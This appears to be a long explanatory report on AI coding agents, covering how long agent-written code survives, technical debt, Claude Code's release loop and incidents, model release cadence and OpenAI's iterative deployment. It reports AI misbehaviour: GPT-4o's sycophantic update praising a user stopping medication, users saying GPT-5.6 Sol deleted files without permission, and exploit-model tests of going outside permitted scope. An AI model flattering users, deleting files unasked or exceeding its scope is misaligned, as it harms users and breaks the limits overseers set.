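When the three-week design was re-run, 91.7% of human lines were still unchanged at the end. The share was lower for Devin (88.6%) and Claude Code (81.8%), as Popescu and colleagues would predict, but higher for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%). When agents were compared with people within the same repositories, only Copilot differed, and its code lasted longer. Three weeks is also a short observation period, and the advantage for agents in *Will It Survive?* appears only after the first two weeks.

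These studies give little support to the idea that projects discard agent code faster than human code. They give only moderate support to the claim that agent code lasts longer, mainly from results for Copilot.

### Faults that stay in the code

A line can also survive with a fault in it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for *technical debt*, shortcuts that save time now but make software harder to maintain later. They ran static analysis, which automatically checks code without executing it, on the files before and after each of about 302,600 commits by five AI coding tools in 6,299 public repositories. They counted any new warning on a line that the commit had changed as a problem the AI had introduced.

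About 9% of the commits contained such problems, 484,366 in total. Most (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables or instructions to ignore every possible error, which make a program harder to maintain without breaking it. Another 6.0% could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security risks. The tools also fixed problems in existing code. They removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

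Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could follow, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the project. Developers of the web-archiving tool ArchiveBox fixed an instruction to ignore every error within hours. In the project Firecrawl, Devin used a variable that didn't exist, and the error lasted 42 days. Devin also wrote a web request in December 2024 without a time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever, and it was still there when the researchers checked.

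Of the problems less than three months old, 21.3% remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If developers cleared up problems at a steady pace, far fewer of the old ones would be left. Developers seem to either deal with a problem early or leave it alone, although the old and new problems come from different commits and probably from different versions of the tools.

Liu and colleagues had no human code for comparison, so the 22.7% figure does not show that problems in AI-written code last longer than those in human code. They also counted a problem as resolved if somebody had deleted or rewritten the whole file, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

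The figure also seems at first to conflict with the survival studies, since more than three quarters of the problems had gone while developers had changed only 28% of agent lines. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each project, including side branches whose code may never have reached the main version, whereas Rahman and colleagues followed only merged code. Developers also have a reason to change a line that an automatic check flags.

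### Why lasting code need not be good code

Suppose an agent writes a 400-line function that calculates invoices. It works, but nobody on the team understands it. When the company adds a new kind of discount, the developers are afraid to change the function, so they write a second one that corrects its output. All 400 lines survive, and in the data they are indistinguishable from lines that survived because they were well written. Willison's experience of getting lost in features he had never reviewed suggests this could happen easily with agent code.

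Code may also last because nobody has a reason to open the file. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files containing agent code developers would later modify. A simple model that used only a file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months did better than models that took the code as input. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the best of the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gurov found that about a quarter of all lines disappear with their file or in a large deletion. These deletions usually target a feature or a module, so they remove good lines along with bad ones.

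The reasons for later changes give some indication of quality. If agent code survived only because its defects were slow to surface, bug fixes should make up a larger share of its later changes than they do for human code. In the re-analysis, after correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues put that share at 24.0% for code from the supervised assistants, 24.4% for Devin's and 23.6% for people's. The similar shares are reassuring, but only for the period studied, which was at most about a year.

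*Will It Survive?* summarises a less reassuring study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, in which 3.68% of agents' pull requests were followed by a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Both rates are low, but the agents' rate is more than 50% higher.

Early replacement doesn't prove that code was poor either, since about three quarters of the changes in the re-analysis fixed no defect. When Devin modified its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. One author read 20 of these changes and judged that 14 continued the original work, for example by adding the next step of the same feature. A developer who delivers a feature in small steps will produce more churn than one who delivers it all at once, and may be working more carefully.

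### From public code in 2025 to private code in 2026

Absolute figures are more useful for judging Cherny's claim that nothing in Claude Code is six months old than a hazard ratio, which only compares agent code with human code in the same project. If a team rewrote all its code every few months, regardless of who wrote it, the ratio would still be about 1. In the main analysis, about 72% of agent lines were still unmodified at the end of 2025, five months to a year after their merge. Gurov, whose data cover 32.5 million lines, estimates that developers take three years to delete half of all lines if each line is followed through moves and edits, or 1.3 years if every moved or edited line is counted as deleted. By either measure, a product that replaces all its code in six months would be very unusual.

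Disposable AI-written code could still exist outside the survival studies, which cover only merged pull requests and so leave out the prototypes and single-use scripts that developers most often mean by the term. People also did most of the later work in the projects studied, making 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code, or 83.7% if commits that name an agent as co-author count as the agent's. The 2025 data doesn't show how long code lasts at a company whose engineers have agents regenerate whole modules.

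The agents have also changed. Every pull request in the two analyses by Rahman and colleagues dates from before August 2025, months before the release of Opus 4.5, and only 31 came from Claude Code. *Will It Survive?* reports a hazard ratio of 1.66 for Claude Code, with an interval from 0.81 to 3.41, and declines to interpret it.

Repeating the comparison inside an AI company would be difficult, because it needs human-written code as a baseline. Even in the public data, about 5.5% of the supposedly human pull requests showed signs of unrecorded AI use, and a team like Cherny's may have hardly any human-written lines left to compare with. His claim would be much easier to check, because Anthropic has the version history of Claude Code and could publish the date on which each line of the current product was written.

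## Rapid iteration in AI products: how it works and what limits it

In rapid iteration, a team builds a change, people use it, the team measures what happened, and then it changes the product again based on the result. The iteration is rapid when little time passes between building a change and finding out whether it was a good idea. Engineers can replace code without learning anything from the old version, so even if Anthropic published the date of every line in Claude Code, the dates would not show how fast the product improves.

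Rapid iteration is different from writing a lot of code. Suppose one team merges 300 pull requests a month and releases its product every quarter, while another merges 30 a month and releases every week. The first team writes far more code but learns from users only four times a year. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Cherny claimed to ship 10 to 30 pull requests a day, which is a measure of volume. A team that skips its tests and ignores complaints isn't iterating rapidly either, because it releases new versions sooner but no longer finds out which of them were mistakes.

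### The Claude Code team's loop

Cherny gave the first prototype of Claude Code to his team about two days after building it. He told Y Combinator that the next day he found the engineer who sits across from him using it to write code. By his account, a group of agents later built the plugins feature (plugins are add-ons to Claude Code) over a weekend without human intervention, and it has hardly changed since.

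Employee trials can quickly rule out an idea. When Claude Code runs a command on the user's computer, it prints the command's output, which can be very long. Cherny replaced this output with a summary and gave the new version to Anthropic's employees for a day. They "revolted" because the full output is useful to people running programs across many machines.

Cat Wu, of the Claude Code team, told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that the team first offers a feature to everyone at Anthropic and to some early customers. The team releases it publicly only once it has enough active users and enough of them keep using it. Wu gave no figures for either threshold. Users can also correct the team's judgement. Wu saw little point in remote control, which lets people steer a session on their laptop from a phone, until users told her that they leave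 the laptop plugged in at night and work from the couch.

Internal use doesn't reveal every problem before release. The team replaced the names of files Claude was reading with a short count, such as "Read one file", because newer models seldom read the wrong file. Employees used this version for a month, but after the release, users on GitHub complained that they wanted the details back. The team added a setting to show them, but some users still objected, and the team kept revising.

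A month of staff use may have missed the problem because Anthropic's employees know the model well and may trust it more than other users do. Retention is also a poor measure of the new display, because an employee who dislikes it will probably keep using Claude Code anyway.

Iteration is slower where a mistake would do more harm. In auto mode, Claude Code acts without asking the user's permission each time, while a second model checks whether each action is acceptable. Anthropic's employees started using auto mode in January 2026, and the company released it to the public on 24 March. Anthropic also hired outsiders to try to trick Claude Code into harmful actions in this mode.

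Agents now do some of the measuring too. Cherny says Claude reads feedback, bug reports and telemetry (automatic records of how the software runs) and suggests what to fix. A team can tell Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the chat program Slack, to watch a channel for bug reports and propose a fix for each one.

### Limiting the damage from a bad change

Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 to version 2.1.116 on 20 April. Anthropic's release notes (2026) have entries for both 9 and 10 November. No team can spend weeks studying each version at this pace, so some faults will reach users. Software teams use several methods to catch faults early or limit their effects.

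| Device | How it works | Faults it helps with | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Run new code and compare the results with the expected ones | Repeatable failures that somebody anticipated | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Feature flag | A switch that turns a feature on or off for chosen users without a new release | A feature that goes wrong, once somebody notices | Faults in code the switch does not control |
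| Release to a small share of users first | Exposes a "canary" group to the change before everyone else | Crashes and other frequent, obvious faults | Rare faults and small drops in quality |
| Logging | Records what the software did | Errors, slow responses and heavy memory use | Poor answers that look normal |
| Rollback | Returns users to an earlier version | Most faults that arrived with a recent change, once somebody notices | Harm the fault has already done |

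Feature flags and rollback shorten the time between noticing a fault and ending it, but they don't detect faults, so they work best when a fault is easy to notice. One such fault was a memory leak in Claude Code 2.1.27, which made the program use more and more of the computer's memory. According to Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026), the company had identified the leak by 20:18 UTC on 31 January, had a fix in place by 20:41, and declared the incident over at 21:06. The notice covers these 48 minutes but doesn't record how long users had the leak before that.

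### How much of the code AI writes

Figures for the share of a company's code that AI writes usually come from the company itself, and they don't all count the same thing. Wu told Willison in July 2026 that Claude Tag produces 65% of the pull requests merged by Anthropic's product engineering team. That figure excludes whatever the engineers make with Claude Code, so the total AI share is presumably higher. Cherny says he has not edited a line of code by hand since November. No outside source has confirmed either claim.

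Outsiders can check for AI use only in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period it covered, 17% of pull requests had them. The true share must be higher, since AI-written code often carries no label. The share may also be different in the private code that runs these companies' products.

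### What faster writing yields

The best evidence from inside a company comes from a software firm that paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

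The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer including idle months, rose by a factor of 2.31, so the company met its target in the tenth month.

Not all of this increase need be due to AI. To estimate AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and then allowed for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, a factor of 1.5. If those colleagues go from 20 to 24 over the same months, a factor of 1.2, the method attributes

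1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25

to AI, a gain of 25%. With the real data, He and colleagues' preferred estimate is a factor of 1.46 at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Their simpler model puts the average gain after adoption at about 42%, while a method that compares adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted puts it at about 14%.

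He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests per developer roughly doubled for new features and rose to 2.6 times the earlier number for bug fixes. It isn't clear from the data whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

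The merge rate fell only a little, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change also fell slightly. These are good signs, but they are weak evidence about faults that nobody noticed or that engineers repaired without undoing the whole change. Reverts per developer still rose by about 40%, because each developer made more pull requests.

Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Claude Code, which Cherny began in September 2024, is new enough that one would expect a large gain. Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

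He and colleagues counted pull requests, which still need more work before they become a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also studied the later stages of that work. They combined public GitHub data with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparisons with developers who were already using AI privately.

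Adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) raised commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are not quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these can't release software directly. Without those agents, the rise in commits is 140%, still far above the rise in releases. The drop is just as clear for only the agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

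More releases don't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they examined, and little change in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't go up in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where many of the gains could be.

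### The work that remains for people

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an economic model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. How far one can replace the other depends on the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human work to match. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to that. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the consequence. If C is the amount of code, H the amount of human work such as reviewing and testing, and both start at 1, then output is

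Y = (½ C⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code without adding human work raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by no more. Doubling the code and increasing human work by 50% raises output by 68%. The weights are invented, but the result explains why faster writing soon stops helping a team that reviews and tests at its old speed.

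Something similar happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% afterwards, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

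Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The opposite appears to be true in open-source projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, perhaps because they are narrower in scope, even though pull requests from most of the agents drew more comments.

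Pull requests can also merge quickly because nobody reviewed them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests made by a person with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. In AI developers' public projects, *Comprehension Audits* found that review rates for AI-written pull requests and others differed by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few active people. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests, which suggests that people are reading code less closely regardless of who wrote it.

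The Claude Code team has reduced the amount of human review it requires. In 2025 Cherny told NPR that an engineer should review every line. By July 2026, according to Wu, people still reviewed all changes to the core of the product, but Claude alone reviewed many changes to its outer layers. This transition took more than six months. The team began with human review of everything, then dropped it for particular files once automated review was catching every issue in them. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the automated reviewer's test cases.

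This approach fits Cherny's general advice, as Fortune (2026) reports it, to find the bottleneck and solve it. Its weakness is that "every issue" can only include issues somebody knows about. A fault that both people and Claude miss doesn't count against either until users run into it.

### When the product gets worse and the model stays the same

Some faults never crash a program. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three in the software and servers that deliver Claude's answers. They made the answers worse in August and early September 2025, although Anthropic had not changed the models.

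The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the number of misdirected requests, which peaked at 16% two days later. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

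The second fault began on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or introduced obvious mistakes into code. On 2 September, engineers rolled back the change that caused it.

The third came from removing old code. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and picking one of the more likely ones at random. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token on one type of chip, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in the precision to which different steps rounded numbers, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. Once the workaround was gone, the shortcut sometimes returned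 completely wrong results. Whether it did could depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Ayende warns of this kind of loss when people replace code that has been in use, and it happened here even though the engineers thought they knew what the workaround was for.

Anthropic had tests and released changes to small groups first. The tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a task can still end well. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

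Small groups are a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are bad when everything works, and a new fault spoils another 0.8%. In a trial with 1,000 requests, the expected number of bad answers rises from 50 to 58. Chance alone often moves that number by 7 in either direction, so the team couldn't tell whether there was a fault. With 100,000 requests, the expected number would rise from 5,000 to 5,800, while chance would often move it by only about 70. The team could then detect the fault, provided it could reliably recognise a bad answer.

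After this episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Six months later, the changes to Claude Code described earlier made the product worse again: a lower default for reasoning, the bug that deleted old reasoning, and the prompt limiting the length of answers. As before, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

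The team's checks failed for partly new reasons. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, which is a problem for a team that relies heavily on trials by employees. An unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid the deletion bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Tests of the default setting did detect slightly worse results at the lower level of reasoning, but the team misjudged how much users would mind. It then added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the default.

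One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 files recording Claude Code sessions, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all her claims, though the symptoms are similar. Fortune (2026) reported in April that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

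Anthropic undid the changes and reset subscribers' usage limits, but neither step repaired what people had made in the meantime. If a developer merged code that Claude wrote after losing track of its reasoning, any faults in that code stayed in the project until somebody found and fixed them.

Rapid iteration made the faults harder to find. The three changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The more changes a team releases at once, the harder it is to tell which of them made the product worse. Claude Code now also has different prompts for different models, and each prompt needs its own tests.

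Better automated review might help. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the code that caused the deletion bug, along with the related repositories, the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with the older Opus 4.6.

For any change that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic also promised gradual rollouts and *soak periods*, in which the change stays in limited use for a while before everyone gets it. Both deliberately slow iteration. A two-week soak period would have delayed the March change, but it would have exposed the bug only if people trying the change had left a session idle for more than an hour, returned, and noticed that Claude had become forgetful.

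## Frequent model releases and the case for learning from use

Anthropic chose to slow some changes to Claude Code with soak periods. Developers face a similar choice with whole models. They can keep testing a model in private, or release it early and learn from how people use it. OpenAI has long argued for releasing successive models this way, a policy it calls *iterative deployment*.

A *model release* gives people outside the company access to a model, or to a changed version of one, that they couldn't use before. Releases differ in how much is new:

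1. A newly trained flagship comes out of a fresh pre-training run and becomes the developer's most capable model. GPT-6 Astra is an example.
2. A further post-trained version starts from a model that already exists. The developer gives it more reinforcement learning or tunes it for one kind of work.
3. A cheaper variant gives up some ability for speed or a lower price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes that model's performance as close to that of the larger Opus 4.8.
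4. A silent update changes the model behind an existing name, and the developer makes no announcement.

Product names are a poor guide to these differences. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol is one name for two versions. unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) explains that OpenAI tuned one for everyday conversation in ChatGPT's Chat tab and left the other, which does longer tasks and programming, unchanged. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points on its index of ability, but hadn't tested the version in the Chat tab. Some launches involve no new model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces a way to run the existing GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster.

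### How often new models appear

Mark Sullivan (2026), in the business magazine *Fast Company*, counted eight flagship releases from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in 2026 up to late September. Anthropic sped up from one release every 46 days in the first half of the year to one every 26 days in the second. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. The time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company, because many releases were repackaged and repriced versions of earlier models.

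Anthropic released its Opus models at a steady pace. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, dates Opus 4.8 to 28 May, Opus 5 to 24 July and Opus 5.5 to 22 September, so the gaps were 57 and 60 days.

OpenAI has released a good deal since then. The dates in the table below come from OpenAI's list of releases, except for those in the last two rows. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* is the source for the first, and unwire.hk dates the release of GPT-6.2 to about a week before it arrived in the Chat tab.

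| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous release | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | | A flagship and two cheaper variants |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 | A newly trained flagship |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 19 | Two cheaper variants |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 7 | An updated cheaper variant |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | 27 | A cheaper variant |
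| GPT-6 Cyber | About 6 November | 11 | A specialised model for security work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | About 17 November | 11 | An updated flagship and cheaper variant |

These releases came about 22 days apart on average. Only those of 9 July, 3 September and 17 November included a new top general model, and they came a little over two months apart on average. That second average would have been shorter if OpenAI had not withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

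Anthropic's Opus, Fable and Mythos models came out on 24 July, 1 September, 22 September and, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, 9 November. The average gap is 36 days, but it falls to 27 with the small Haiku 5.5, which CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* places in October. Anthropic appears to have slowed since Sullivan's count only if Haiku 5.5 is excluded.

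Figures for the whole industry are even harder to interpret. 新智元 adds at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers to those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and arrives at one new flagship roughly every six days. That rate depends as much on the number of companies as on their speed. Ten companies that each release a model every 60 days together release one every six days, even if none has sped up. For this reason, Segreto looks at companies one at a time in *The Release Clock*, and concludes, with qualifications, that releases have accelerated since GPT-4.

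### Why the gaps are short

AI developers respond to rivals' releases within days. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released or updated models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that everyone was iterating faster, partly because they had returned from their summer holidays (IT之家, *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other, part of what Nolan calls a price war (*What AI slowdown?*, 2026). Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

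A developer that falls behind can lose customers quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that, according to figures from the web hosting company Vercel, a model's use halves about every six weeks. Vercel's customers are software teams, who can probably change models more easily than most buyers.

Investors matter too, since both companies plan to sell shares to the public. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and began presenting its share offering to investors the next day. Those dates could be a coincidence, but Arun Chandrasekaran, of the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that AI companies time releases to keep market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes, of the financial data firm PitchBook, said the companies have to show that their spending can produce repeated achievements and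 not just one. He also asked whether faster releases bring lasting profits or only shorten the life of each model.

Variants also cost much less to make than flagships. Once a developer has paid for pre-training, it can post-train the same base model many times. OpenAI hopes to do this with the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zvi quotes.

AI-assisted research may also be making releases more frequent. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for every day a person worked. Both figures are self-reported, and OpenAI's measures hours worked, not results. Arnal Dayaratna, of the research firm IDC, questions whether AI is yet improving itself in this way. He told Sullivan that any acceleration comes from a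 better understanding of what the market wants and from competition from open models.

The release dates support Dayaratna's view so far. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, wholly new flagships should also be arriving faster, and they have not yet done so. That could still happen, because a flagship released in September began training months before Claude's share of the research reached 26%.

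### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first became known for releasing a model in steps with GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, gave several universities access for research and worked on ways to detect the model's writing. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

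However, a staged release gives people time to prepare only until somebody else releases an equivalent model. Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own model of the same size in August.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and let customers send requests to its own computers, which allowed it to watch for misuse and cut off users. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that it had worried most about political disinformation, but had also found uses that it had not foreseen or that were more common than it expected, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

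By 2023 OpenAI had turned this experience into a general policy. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that people and institutions need a gradual transition to AI systems as capable as humans, with each release quickly followed by corrections. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 suited a world in which such systems arrive in one sudden jump. By then OpenAI expected continuous progress, in which a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one.

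In 2026 OpenAI again began to limit who gets its most capable models first. It gave GPT-5.6 a limited preview before the general release, staggering the rollout at the US government's request, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers it had approved for advanced security work, and expects to widen access gradually. These are staged releases, which control who can use a particular model and when. A company can stage its releases without practising iterative deployment, which concerns the whole series of models, and vice versa.

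The argument for iterative deployment has four premises:

1. Use reveals faults and misuse that tests miss.
2. If each model is only a little more capable than the one before, a release can add only a little harm.
3. People and institutions adapt better to AI when they meet it gradually.
4. Developers can correct faults before they do serious damage.

These points imply that releasing models early and often is safer than developing them in private and then releasing a far more capable one.

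### Learning from users

Some faults are too rare for any affordable test to find. Suppose a model deletes the wrong files once in every 100,000 sessions. A test of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing this, but ten million sessions of public use would produce about 100 cases. Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that several users said the model had deleted files without their permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations.

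However, the 100 people who lose files in the example never agreed to take part in a test. A developer can reduce that number by starting with fewer users. About 300,000 sessions would give a 95% chance of at least one case, with three cases expected. Learning from use is therefore a good argument for staged release, but a weaker one for giving a new model to everybody at once. The argument also assumes that the people affected notice and complain. Someone who loses a folder will, but people may be pleased with a model that slowly reinforces a false belief, and so not report it.

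### Whether the steps are small

A small change in a model's name can accompany a large change in its abilities. In an OpenAI test, GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) for 948 known flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, did so for 166 on the same testing system.

Frequent releases also leave less time to learn from each one. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol seven days after GPT-6 Sol. A week may be long enough to discover that a model crashes a popular program, but not to discover that students who rely on it learn less. At the end of September, less than a month after Astra's release, Zvi argued that new versions were coming too fast and that developers could skip one without losing much.

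OpenAI could answer that fewer releases would only make each step larger. This is true if research continues at the same speed, so the objection is to the pace of research as well as of release. OpenAI can also reduce the effect of a large step by limiting who has access, as it did with GPT-6 Cyber. Successive versions can become safer too. In OpenAI's tests without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside its permitted scope 94.49% of the time and GPT-6 Cyber 99.93% of the time, a drop from about 55 failures in 1,000 tests to fewer than one. It is unclear from OpenAI's figures how much of this improvement came from watching customers and how much from its own testing.

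### Whether society adapts

A software developer in Bengaluru told Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* that he used to plan a six-month project for five engineers with some confidence. After two more model releases, he said, one or two people might be able to do it. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI start-up Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem. Managers spend time and money comparing the prices and abilities of products that soon change again. If software companies struggle to plan around these releases, schools and courts are unlikely to find it easier.

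Three days after Astra's release began, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns" in AI research and deployment because he thought humanity was not prepared for such a rapid rise in machine intelligence.

Defenders of early release can reply that secrecy would leave people even less prepared. ChatGPT, which anyone could try, drew far more attention to language models than earlier research papers had. But developers can give some kinds of warning without releasing the model to everyone. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI sent the evidence and proposed repairs to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla soon began fixing the flaws. This did not require giving Firefox's users access to GPT-6 Cyber.

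### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

The best-known attempt to correct a released model concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

People soon noticed that ChatGPT had become far too agreeable. They posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and, in one case, a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

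OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably came about. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the reward used in reinforcement learning. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the influence of the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases. The update also included other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

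Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others the old, and they seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

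By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough complaints to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the sycophancy without altering the model's weights. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. When the rollback began, the sycophantic version had been fully deployed for about three days in a product with about 500 million weekly users.

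Public use revealed how serious a fault missed by OpenAI's tests was, as proponents of iterative deployment would predict. But OpenAI could have learned much of this without releasing the update, because its own testers had already noticed something wrong. Small-scale use had been misleading, because people in the A/B test liked the version that was worse for them, just as the people pressing thumbs-up had during training. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, test for sycophancy, offer some users a trial phase, and announce even subtle updates.

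Reversing the update was fairly easy because GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's own computers and the company still had the earlier version. Changing the prompt also gave the company more time. But anyone who had stopped taking medication or quarrelled with a relative after ChatGPT encouraged it still had to deal with the consequences after the rollback.

### What a developer cannot take back

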